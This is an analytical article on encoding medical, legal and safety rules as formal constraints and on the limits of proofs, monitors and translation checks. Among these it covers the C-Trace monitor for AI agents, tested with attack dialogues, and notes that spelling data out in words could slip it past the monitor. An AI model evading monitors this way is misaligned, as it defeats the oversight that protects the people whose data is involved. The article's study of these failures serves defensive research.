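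The bottom row, which follows from the definition, would let the AI system use its prediction after all. Bouzinier and colleagues chose the lenient version because legitimate rules sometimes mix kinds of evidence, and a strict version would raise too many false alarms. They have not yet built a way to exclude a kind of evidence, which is needed when a rule for enrolling patients in trials must not consider ethnicity.

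Classifying the evidence takes judgement too. Bouzinier and colleagues classify PolyPhen, a prediction program, as population genetics because it relies on evolutionary data, although people commonly assume that it measures how a variant affects a protein's function. The paper also lists two methods for one common field, the frequency of a variant in the population, even though its rules allow only one.

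A rule can satisfy every declaration and still be medically unsound. If someone raised the cut-off for a "common" variant from 1% to 50%, the rule would still use the same kind of evidence, so the check would pass.

### Where the judgement went

Rules captured the clinicians' general decisions well. The guardrail's formulas contain the triggers, the exception for disordered eating and the rule against adding two moderate grades together, and a solver can protect all of them from careless edits. The clinicians have not yet answered four of the questions to the language model or settled the wording of the message that replaces a blocked reply, which may matter more to a person in distress than the rule that triggered it.

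In the guardrail and in VerClin, a language model makes the judgements about individual people, such as whether a message expresses despair or whether a symptom fits a description. Clinicians wrote or reviewed the guardrail's rules, but they do not see the conversations. It is therefore misleading to call such a system's verdicts "clinician-led", though the term is accurate for its rules.

A project on older patients with dementia and other conditions left more to clinicians. Gencturk, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services*, started from 25 guidelines. Clinicians first merged these into a single agreed text, which resolved many of the conflicts between them before programming began. The team then wrote 296 rules. Where automation was not practical, the software displays the guidance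 as a card for clinicians to read. The advice on one card is to discuss, before changing a prescription, whether the patient takes the tablets as prescribed.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, make a similar distinction in software that helps teams of clinicians plan care. They treat mandatory practice requirements as hard constraints, and optional handbooks and medical literature as guidance that clinicians can weigh against a patient's circumstances. They also found that clinicians in the same discipline can judge the same patient differently because they have treated different patients in the past. Writing a rule for such a case would mean choosing one clinician's experience over another's.

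## Establishing the facts the constraints depend on

A dialysis machine can apply its alarm rule only after something has determined whether a bolus is active, how much fluid has gone in and whether the alarm is sounding. A proof that the machine follows the rule assumes those facts are correct, but they come from sensors, databases, people or learned models, which fail in different ways.

Sensor error is the easiest to allow for, because it usually has a known maximum. Suppose the volume limit is 400 mL and the meter is accurate to within 10 mL. An alarm that sounds at any reading above 390 mL will catch every overload, because a true volume above 400 mL always gives a reading above 390 mL. The alarm may also sound at true volumes just over 380 mL, so the encoded constraint is slightly stricter than the requirement.

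Nothing limits how wrong a database field can be. It contains whatever someone entered, perhaps late or under a different definition from the programmer's. People can judge cases that no designer foresaw, but they are slow and disagree with each other, as the clinicians who labelled messages about self-harm did. A learned model can read text and images in bulk, but its error rate is an average over past test cases and doesn't limit how wrong it can be about the next one.

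### How misread facts weaken a proved rule

Suppose a verdict depends on k facts, and each reading is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that every fact is right is:

(1 − e)ᵏ

| Error rate per fact | 4 facts | 15 facts | 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 98.5% | 95.1% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 86.0% | 60.5% |
| 5% | 81.5% | 46.3% | 7.7% |

The mental-health guardrail takes fifteen facts from a language model. If the model got each fact right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, all fifteen would be correct for about 86% of replies, however thoroughly a solver had checked the rules. Real errors often occur together, since one sarcastic message can mislead the model on several questions. Even so, with k facts and an error rate of e for each, the chance that all are correct is at least 1 − ke, or 85% here. Some errors leave the verdict unchanged,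 but a verdict that depends on a single fact is only as reliable as the model's reading of that fact.

When violations are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of reports. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions break a rule, and a model gets the deciding fact wrong for 5% of the actions that break it and 5% of those that don't. It catches 95 violations, misses five and raises 495 false alarms, so about five in six of its reports are wrong.

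These calculations also assume that somebody knows the error rate. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, doubt that anyone does for deep learning. Physics lets a regulator infer that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30, but there is no comparable theory for predicting a neural network's behaviour on new inputs from its test results. In the paper's example, a regulator tests a talking toy on dangerous requests that all happen to contain the word "help". The toy could pass by refusing any request with that word, then explain how to build a bomb to a child who phrased the request differently. An error rate measured in testing still holds for new cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, but a regulator rarely knows that new cases will be drawn that way.

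### Proofs about perception

The obvious specification for a tumour detector is that it reports a tumour exactly when there is one, but nobody can write "there is a tumour" as a formula over pixels. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same point with the example of a physicist who can program a rocket's steering but can't program the way they recognise their own mother.

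Proofs about neural networks therefore usually establish a substitute called local robustness. Take one image x and a small number ε. The property is that no change of at most ε to each pixel alters the network's answer:

for all x′: (|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i) ⇒ answer(x′) = answer(x)

This property covers more images than anyone could test, and it rules out a known weakness where invisible changes to an image flip the answer. But a network can satisfy it and still mistake a shadow for a tumour, as long as it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered copy of the image. If the specification requires the correct answer instead of an unchanged one, a person has to supply the correct answer for that image. The formula also leaves out most of what changes between real scans, such as the patient's position or the make of scanner, because these alter many pixels by more than ε. Increasing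 ε eventually makes the property false for any useful network, because the permitted changes would then include turning a healthy scan into a diseased one.

The field's annual competition shows what such proofs can cover. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A typical task is one image of a handwritten digit, one value of ε and a time limit. A benchmark may contain 100 such tasks at 3.6 minutes each. Solving them all gives proofs only about inputs within ε of those 100 images. Some tasks encode safety conditions, which is easier when a network's inputs are a few physical quantities instead of pixels. The organisers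 still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

Arithmetic also causes problems, because many tools use exact real numbers while the network runs on rounded ones. Under earlier rules, which allowed a small tolerance, the judges could in principle accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to satisfy the specification exactly to overrule a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the boundary can still depend on the details of the computation.

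Stanovsky and colleagues add that verification is intractable for large models. They write that even checking that a language model always starts a sentence with a capital letter is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This is limited evidence of intractability, because solvers routinely settle individual NP-complete problems. The missing definition of "tumour" is a more basic obstacle because a faster solver would not remove it.

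One way to avoid specifying perception is to specify the whole system instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers can formalise the safety of a self-driving car even when they cannot formalise correct object detection. "The car never touches a pedestrian" is a condition on positions, and engineers can check it in a simulator, where the position of every object is known. On a real road, the car has to estimate those positions using the same unspecified perception.

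### Surgical phases in the right order

Another approach is to leave the concept undefined and constrain how its labels fit together. Baxter and Jannin (2026), in *Hallucinations and constraints*, apply this to software that monitors an operation, in this case a robot-assisted hysterectomy (removal of the uterus), and labels each moment with a phase. No formula defines "anterior dissection", but surgeons agree that it comes before the uterus is removed. Twenty rules of this kind describe a simplified operation, including that preparation comes first and closing comes last.

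The rules take effect in the network's output layer, which normally picks the most probable phase for each moment separately. Baxter and Jannin instead make it pick the most probable sequence of phases that obeys the rules, so a forbidden order cannot appear. They tested the method on simulated operations, with phase lengths taken from four real operations.

| Constraint on the output | Moments labelled correctly | Ordering errors |
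|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 9.7 |
| The general rules | 62.9% | 0 |
| The actual order of phases in that operation | 64.5% | 0 |

The labels follow the required order, as guaranteed, and accuracy rises, but more than a third of the moments still have the wrong label. The simulation also generated its operations from the model that supplied the rules, so the rules were never wrong. Baxter and Jannin describe the result as a check of the method, not evidence about real surgery.

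The rules for an operating theatre can be wrong. The recommended way to choose them is a structured survey in which many experienced surgeons work towards a consensus. The surgeons must decide whether the rules should describe good practice or every reasonable operation. Describing only good practice excludes some operations that surgeons perform, but rules broad enough to allow every reasonable operation exclude few errors. Baxter and Jannin acknowledge that their own rules are too narrow, because surgeons sometimes do part of the anterior dissection earlier than the rules allow.

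If a surgeon begins closing, notices bleeding and goes back to an earlier phase, the software cannot output that sequence because it treats closing as the final phase. It has to mislabel something, and a hospital that used the labels to check whether surgeons followed the protocol would always find perfect compliance. Constraints on the facts can therefore hide violations that a constraint on behaviour is meant to catch. Baxter and Jannin raise the related question of who is responsible when the surgeon has departed from the plan and the software has not.

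The method enforces a rule only if a breach can be detected from two neighbouring moments alone. It can't enforce a rule such as "a certain phase must occur at some point", because no pair of neighbouring moments shows that the phase is missing.

### What a finite record can show

Run-time monitoring checks a log of a system's events against constraints, either while the system operates or afterwards. *Monitoring the GDPR* (Arfelt, Basin and Debois, 2019) identifies which parts of the EU's data protection law a program could check this way, and gives formulas for provisions in eight of the law's 99 articles. Many of the other articles concern national authorities, or duties such as appointing a data protection officer, and have little to do with a system's behaviour.

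In their logic, the operator ONCE means that something is true now or was true earlier, and the operator EVENTUALLY means that something is true now or will be true later. EVENTUALLY can include a deadline.

| Duty | Formula, simplified | Can a finite log show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Use data only with consent or another legal ground | use ⇒ ONCE (consent ∨ legal ground) | Yes, at the moment of use |
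| Erase data on request | request ⇒ EVENTUALLY within 30 days, delete | Yes, after 30 days |
| Do not keep data for ever | collect ⇒ EVENTUALLY delete | No |
| Do not collect unnecessary data | collect ⇒ EVENTUALLY use | No |

The bottom two formulas have no deadline, so no finite log can show that they have been violated. A company that has kept a file for forty years might still delete it tomorrow. A programmer can make the storage rule checkable by adding a time limit, but the law requires only that data be kept no longer than necessary, so the programmer would be choosing the limit. The formula for unnecessary data is also too strict, because airlines have good reason to collect emergency contacts they may never use.

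The 30-day formula can also be too lenient, though this is a smaller flaw. The law requires erasure "without undue delay", with a month as the outer limit, but a company that could delete a file in a minute satisfies the formula even if it waits 29 days.

Monitoring also cannot be used to assess the content of messages. A log can show that a company sent someone an explanation of how it uses their data, but not whether the explanation was adequate. Arfelt and colleagues leave that assessment to human auditors, who can inspect a sample of the messages while the monitoring program checks that every message was sent.

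One test of the formulas used the records of a foundation that gives grants to lawyers and architects, with 12,151 events from 587 applications. The log contained no entries called "consent" or "delete", so these had to be inferred from other entries. "Application received" was treated as consent, because applicants couldn't submit the form without ticking a box. "Approve" was treated as a legal ground for using the applicant's bank account number.

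The monitor found 17 violations. In seven cases the foundation had an account number before it approved the grant. In eight, an applicant withdrew and nobody deleted the application. One payment had no approval on record, and one appeared in the log after the case had closed. The log predates the law, so the foundation did not yet have to comply.

The payment without an approval could mean that nobody approved the grant or that somebody did and failed to log it, and the monitor gives the same report in both cases. Translating the log can also hide violations. Arfelt and colleagues treated "Complete" as the deletion of the applicant's data, reasoning that the foundation had no further reason to keep it. If the files stayed on a server, the translated log would still show a deletion.

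According to *Consent verification monitoring* (2022), the 2019 formulas also leave purpose out of consent, so under them an applicant's agreement to a review of the application would also permit advertising. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) include purpose and prevent breaches rather than just detecting them. Their enforcer can block an action if the system always requests permission first, and can trigger one, such as a deletion, if the system gives it a way to do so.

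A monitor can detect violations reliably only if the system reports every relevant action. An employee who copies a customer list onto a memory stick may generate no event, in which case the monitor would miss any violation. Hublet and colleagues list ten conditions that a formal specification should meet. A tool can check one of them, whether the policy is enforceable. Technical or legal experts have to assess the rest, including whether the system reports everything it should.

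### Monitoring an AI agent

AI agents complicate the record because much of what they do is in ordinary language. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, present C-Trace, a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools. It turns each message and tool call into an event, labels the event with categories of personal data and with purposes, and blocks it if it breaks one of four rules:

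- **Consent:** the agent needs an earlier consent for the same purpose, unless the company has declared that purpose a legitimate interest.
- **Purpose:** the company must have declared the purpose in advance.
- **Minimisation:** a tool call may carry only the categories that its purpose needs.
- **Erasure:** after a deletion request, the agent must not disclose that person's identity.

Each rule looks only at the present and the past, so the monitor can decide at once. A violation of the erasure rule, for example, is:

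mentions person s ∧ ONCE (erasure request for s)

Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent that they agreed to marketing yesterday and asks to be signed up. C-Trace blocks the marketing email because only the company's own consent form can create a consent event. This is a sensible design because whether the customer consented is determined by a database, which is much harder to manipulate through conversation than a language model.

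Kahani and colleagues ran 400 attack dialogues against each of four agents, which handled shopping, air travel, medical records and banking. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and were instructed not to refuse. When the monitor received every data category correctly, it missed no violations and raised no false alarms. They note that this result was guaranteed, because the test for a violation used the same events and policy as the monitor. Two further implementations of the rules gave identical verdicts on every dialogue compared, which is good evidence that the logic is sound but doesn't show whether the facts supplied to it are correct.

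They then removed data categories at random from what the monitor received. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four agents.

| Violations missed | 10% of categories removed | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 5–10% | 12–28% | 37–53% |
| Purpose | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimisation | 2–3% | 8–24% | 20–45% |
| Erasure | 0–12% | 12–33% | 16–60% |

The consent figures are about what simple arithmetic predicts. A marketing email may contain only one category of personal data, the customer's address. If the monitor misses it 10% of the time, it has no personal data to apply the rule to in those cases and lets about 10% of such emails through. When the experimenters instead added false categories at a rate of 10%, up to 16% of harmless dialogues set off an alarm.

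The row of zeros is misleading. The purpose rule held up because the experiment never disturbed the purpose labels, which come mostly from a table that assigns each tool a purpose. If a curious member of staff has an agent look up a customer "for support", the lookup is still labelled "support".

Random noise is also an easier test than a deliberate attack. Someone trying to get data past the monitor could spell out an email address in words, and would repeat whatever worked. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not reproduce every way a real text extractor can fail, and conclude that reliability depends more on extracting the facts than on the logic of the policy.

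The facts also do not settle every legal question. As a cross-check, a language model read the articles of the law and judged a sample of the violations. Its judgments matched the experiment's own test in 88% of cases overall but only 71% for consent, partly because it is debatable when a message sent through a support channel needs consent.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proof from software to its effects on the world. Their "guaranteed safe" systems have three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

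They grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none at all, through simulators learned from data, to models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people want. In between are logical formulas containing concepts such as "harm", where a neural network classifies what counts as harm. A proof using such a formula shows only that the network will classify the outcome as harmless. They warn that a measure that works in normal conditions can fail once a capable system optimises against it, and a network that misclassifies some harms could fail in this way.

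The guarantee also weakens with time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this gives 90.5% over 100 steps and 36.8% over 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, the model can be wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps. These percentages are minimums, because a model error may not cause harm.

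One of their examples is a system for medical diagnosis. Its world model would describe the human body and the environment, and its specification would require precise diagnoses and effective treatment. Both are still written in English, and "effective" needs to be encoded as much as "appropriate" does.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that such a world model is out of reach. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and biology and medicine have no complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson's example is a machine that must never make harmful DNA. Predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life. Even with perfect rules, someone would have to measure the body's initial state. A buyer would also need to know that the physical machine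 matches the one in the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. They answer the general objection by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, replied to Dickson that engineers should design new systems so that proof is possible, instead of trying to verify existing ones.

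The more convincing reply is to choose a narrower target. The proposal mentions DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a list of known sequences doesn't require simulating a body, though it would not stop a new virus. The proposal also suggests modelling people by allowing every behaviour they might show, without predicting which they will choose. For a pain-relief pump, this means proving that the dose stays under 5 mL an hour no matter when the patient presses the button. The proof needs a model of the pump but not of the patient's mind. Dickson's objection still applies to the biological question of whether 5 mL is safe for this patient.

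The British research agency ARIA has funded work on the idea since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency dropped plans to develop specialised AI for the purpose because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary skills. The leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Nora Ammann took over as director in 2026. Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. In it, Ammann also considers timely international agreement on releasing powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" less likely than before.

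The programme, which ends in late 2027, now starts with cybersecurity, and medical-device controllers and epidemiology appear only in lists of possible later uses. Neither director gives the difficulty of modelling biology as a reason for the change, so it doesn't prove Dickson right. But a firewall's surroundings are largely other software, which is about the easiest kind of environment to model. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics, Ammann suggests the goal may have to become proving a model consistent rather than correct, though a consistent model can still be wrong about the disease.

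## Testing whether an encoding means what the text says

A solver can compare two formulas, but not a formula with a sentence in a statute, so people have to test indirectly whether an encoding matches its text. Most tests repeat part of the translation and check for mismatches.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent encoders | One text, given to several people or models | The points on which their formulas differ | Misreadings they share |
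| Round trip | A formula, and a second formula made from an English translation of the first | Whether the two formulas are equivalent | Anything the first formula left out |
| Blind back-translation | The text, and a description of the formula by a model that has not seen the text | A judgement on whether the two mean the same | Differences that the translator or the judge overlooks |
| Expert review | The text, the formula, and knowledge of the law or of medicine | Corrections, and decisions on ambiguous points | Whatever the expert overlooks, and questions no court has settled |

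### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Even a speed limit, which looks like the easiest law to encode, can produce very different results when different programmers encode it. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented an experiment in which 52 programmers automated speed limit enforcement. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, each programmer worked alone to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets for the same hour-long commute, using the speeds recorded by the car and a file of the speed limits. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

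The programmers presumably agreed that driving faster than the limit is speeding, but the limit does not determine how many offences a continuous record contains. In an invented example, a sensor takes one reading a second while a driver exceeds the limit by 3 mph for 40 seconds, drops below it for five, then exceeds it by 8 mph for 20.

| Rule for issuing tickets | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 60 |
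| One for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| One for each unbroken stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| One for each unbroken stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

A police officer with a speed gun rarely faces this question, and most officers allow a tolerance of 5 to 10 mph, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The car also exceeded the limit on hills during the commute, even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit.

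The programmers were computer science students without legal training, and they did not all have the same instructions. One group had to implement "the letter of the law", while others worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed, so some of the spread came from the design of the experiment. Lawyers might have produced a narrower range, but they would also have had to decide how to count offences, because a road sign does not specify this.

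### Three lawyers and a copyright statute

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) ran a smaller experiment with three research assistants who did have legal training. The assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in a programming language based on defeasible deontic logic, which can represent both duties and priorities between rules. In the first week, each worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, such as copying for research or parody. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on names for the main terms in another three sections, then encoded those sections alone.

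The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of items two coders shared by the average number each had written. Two coders with 50 names each and six in common would score 12%. The table gives the average scores before and after the researchers tidied the code, for example by removing words such as "the" and putting verbs in the present tense.

| | Names of terms | Rules |
|---|---|---|
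| Week 1, as written | 4.3% | 0% |
| Week 2, as written | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Week 1, tidied | 39.6% | 16.9% |
| Week 2, tidied | 84.9% | 38.7% |

The 0% does not mean that the coders disagreed about the law. The program that measured similarity compared strings of characters, so it counted these two encodings as different:

(A ∨ B) ⇒ C

A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C

They have the same effect, and a solver could have shown this once the names matched. The improvement in the second week is also hard to interpret. Witt and colleagues gave the coders different sections that week so that familiarity with the text would not explain the result, but some sections may be easier for coders to encode the same way.

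Some of the remaining differences did concern the law. One section lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations, while the third wrote them as plain conditions, which drops the duty to consider them. The third coder also treated "research or study" as a single term, although an Australian court had considered the two activities separately in 1990. The single term can still give the right answer, but it doesn't show the person applying it that there are two questions to consider.

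Agreeing on names in advance made the encodings easier to combine but less independent. If the three had settled on a misleading term, all three encodings would have contained it, and comparing them would have shown no difference.

### Two models reading the same trial criteria

A study from November 2026 shows how much agreement can depend on what encoders receive in advance. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, gave pairs of AI models the eligibility criteria of clinical trials, which determine who may take part. The study covered only criteria with numbers, such as a minimum age. One model, the Specifier, turned the criteria into a formula. The other, the Implementer, wrote a program that accepts or rejects patients. Dafny then tried to prove, for every possible patient:

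program accepts the patient ⇔ formula is true of the patient

In an early version of the experiment, both models received the same list of facts, which a program had extracted from the text. The proof succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. Because neither model had to read the criteria, this result was not evidence that they read them the same way.

Maji then had each model read the original text separately. The Implementer received the names of the Specifier's variables, but not its thresholds. The table gives the results for 96 documents, excluding those where a model produced nothing to compare.

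| Specifier | Implementer | Agreed | One model missed something | Contradicted each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Even when one model played both roles, its two encodings matched on only 54 of 91 documents. But Maji had told the Specifier to keep to the literal wording, and had told the Implementer to work out what the trial's designers meant and allowed it to infer numbers that the text only implied. For "adults under 65", the Specifier might write only "age < 65", while the Implementer would add "age ≥ 18". The proof would then fail even though both had followed their instructions.

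The 59.3% therefore doesn't measure how often two careful readers of the same kind would agree. The instructions may also help explain why the strongest pair did worse than the older model paired with itself. More capable models might follow conflicting instructions more closely, though the experiment did not test this. Swapping the two GPT-4.1 models lowered agreement from 53.0% to 14.3%, but it also changed which model read literally, so the cause of that drop is unclear too.

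Still, the choice between the two ways of reading arises outside experiments. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that people long treated coding law as literal translation, and that researchers now question the value of that approach.

Agreement also fell as the number of conditions rose. With one model in both roles, the readings agreed on 79% of documents with one to three conditions, 53% of those with four to seven, and 15% of those with eight or more. Much of this drop comes from compounding, as with misread facts. If two readers agree on each condition 89% of the time, independently of the other conditions, they agree on every condition in 79% of documents with two conditions, 56% with five, 31% with ten, and 0.3% with 50. Complete agreement is therefore an unrealistic standard for a long regulation,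 and it makes more sense to examine each disagreement separately.

A successful proof could also be worthless. In one case, the Implementer's program called the Specifier's formula and returned its answer, so the two could not differ. In another, no patient could satisfy the agreed formula. Maji's additional checks caught both problems. When two readings conflicted, however, the checks could not show which model was right, because the study had no correct encodings for comparison.

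Test sets of supposedly correct encodings can also be flawed. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) compares formulas from several AI generators and uses the differences to guide the generators towards one answer. It removed 48% of the examples in existing test sets because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

### From formula to English and back

The round trip, which Hall and Eiers also used on a pain-relief pump, needs only one encoder. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied it to 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law:

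1. A language model translates the rule into a formula, F₁.
2. In a separate call, it translates F₁ into English without seeing the rule.
3. In another separate call, it translates that English into a formula, F₂.
4. An SMT solver looks for a situation in which F₁ and F₂ give different answers.

On the first pass, F₁ and F₂ were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the type of law. When they differed, a model diagnosed which translation had gone wrong and that step ran again, up to three times. The best combination, with GPT-5.2 translating and Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosing, reached 91% equivalence for traffic law and 95% for wildlife law.

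The encodings may have improved less than these pass rates did, because only a repair to the first translation changes F₁, the formula that people would use. Repairing a later step can be appropriate, since the mistake may have occurred there, but it raises the pass rate without changing F₁.

The test also cannot recover anything lost in the first translation. Take an invented rule that a driver may pass on the right if the road is wide enough and passing is safe. Suppose the model leaves out safety:

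road wide enough ⇒ may pass on the right

The English version of this formula does not mention safety, so F₂ will not either. The solver finds the two formulas equivalent, so the encoding passes.

To look for such losses, Amrollahi and colleagues used another language model to compare each original rule with the English from the second step. Across all their configurations, it classified the meanings as unrelated or contradictory for 16% of the rules that passed the solver's test and 29% of those that failed. Passing is therefore some evidence that an encoding is faithful, but not strong evidence. The 16% is not a reliable error rate either, because the comparison model was general-purpose, and similar or different wording can easily cause errors in its comparisons.

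For 26 rules, at least one of the models failed with every repair method. The researchers found four causes: the fixed vocabulary lacked a term, conditions with "and" and "or" were nested, an exception changed meaning in translation, or a numerical limit depended on another fact. NeuroSTAR likewise found that missing vocabulary was the main obstacle to formalizing driving law. Amrollahi and colleagues translated each rule in isolation, so they did not test whether a model would notice an exception in another part of the code.

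### Describing the formula without seeing the requirement

A more direct approach is to show a language model the requirement and the formula and ask whether they match. But a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to read the formula as describing sorting and may overlook what is missing. *claimcheck*, from October 2026, splits the work between two models. The first describes the formula in English without seeing the requirement. The second, the judge, compares that description with the requirement without seeing the formula.

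Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a program that should remove the first element of a list. Its specification requires the output to be:

input[0 .. length − 1]

In Dafny, this means everything except the last element. The first model described it that way, and the judge detected the mismatch with the requirement, which was about the first element.

The researchers tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. The Dafny pairs came from textbook programs, and the rest were competition mathematics problems in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. About a third of the pairs contained a formula rewritten without changing its meaning, so a judge could not score well just by noticing which formulas looked edited.

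The scores below are macro recall, which is the average of the share of faithful formulas that the judge accepted and the share of defective ones that it rejected.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the requirement and the formula | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same prompt, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
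| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

The middle row is the fairer comparison because claimcheck's judge also had the list. Hiding the requirement from the first model did help. When the researchers showed that model the requirement, the share of defective formulas that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

All 182 defective contracts in the Dafny set passed Dafny's own verification, as specifications with missing clauses did in the earlier sorting example. Of these, claimcheck rejected 94.5%, and it accepted 91.7% of the faithful contracts. Suppose a team had 1,000 similar encodings, 100 of them defective. At those rates, claimcheck would accept about 831, including five or six defective ones. The team would need to look more closely at the other 169, about 75 of which would be faithful.

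The results are less favourable on Lean, where claimcheck caught 88.4% of the defects and the single prompt with the list caught 95.9%. Claimcheck's average was higher there only because it accepted more of the faithful formulas, which helps little if the main concern is accepting a defective one. There was also less room for improvement with a stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored between 91.4% and 94.8% with the simplest prompt. With that judge, a version of claimcheck that also showed it the formula scored within a point of the prompt with the list. *Mathesis*, an earlier study that Amster and colleagues cite, found that back-translation did worse than a direct comparison.

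None of the 3,234 requirements was a legal or clinical duty. They were short and self-contained, and most had a definite meaning. If a formula for "appropriate accuracy" used a predicate called "accuracy appropriate", its English description might match the legal text word for word, and the judge would find no mismatch.

### What 99.4% soundness measures

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes Automated Reasoning checks, a service Amazon sells that uses agreement between translations to check chatbots' answers. A language model first turns a company's policy, such as an airline's refund rules, into formulas. When a chatbot answers a customer, three language models each translate the answer into the same vocabulary. The service approves the answer only if the three translations agree and a solver proves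 that the answer follows from the policy.

In Amazon's version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4%. In logic, a sound method never proves anything false, but here the word has a statistical definition:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

The service wrongly approved ten answers in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or about 99.4%. The denominator includes every correct answer and every rejection. A service that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything in this test would still score 67%, because about two thirds of the answers were correct.

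The service approved 1.8% of the incorrect answers. Of the 179 answers it approved, 5.6% were wrong. It approved only 14.9% of the correct answers (its recall).

An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score higher on their definition of soundness by withholding approval, so they also report recall. They chose the definition because companies wanted to know how often a request would lead to a wrong approval. This is a reasonable concern, but the rate depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If every answer had been incorrect and the service had approved the same 1.8% of them, its soundness would have been 98.2%.

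The experiment also shows that requiring translations to agree prevents wrong approvals but loses many correct ones. With a single translation, the service wrongly approved 27 answers and correctly approved 317. Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals to 10 and correct approvals to 169. Repeating the translation of an answer also cannot correct a mistake in the formulas for the policy itself.

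### Why encoders can agree and be wrong

If a solver shows that two encodings of the same text differ, at most one of them can be faithful. If they are equivalent, both may be faithful or both may contain the same mistake. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence that a reading is right when the encoders are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two encoders each misread 10% of requirements, and each requirement has only one plausible misreading. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with the case where half of each encoder's errors come from wording that misleads both.

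| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81.0% | 85.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| They disagree | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Share of agreed readings that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.8% |

The encoders with shared errors agree more often, but their agreed readings are almost five times as likely to be wrong. Adding more encoders with the same weakness would not help. Repeated calls to one language model probably have this problem, and different models trained on much of the same text may have it too. VERIMED's five translations of the 22.5 mmHg rule for the dialysis machine all agreed, but the resulting formula disabled an alarm.

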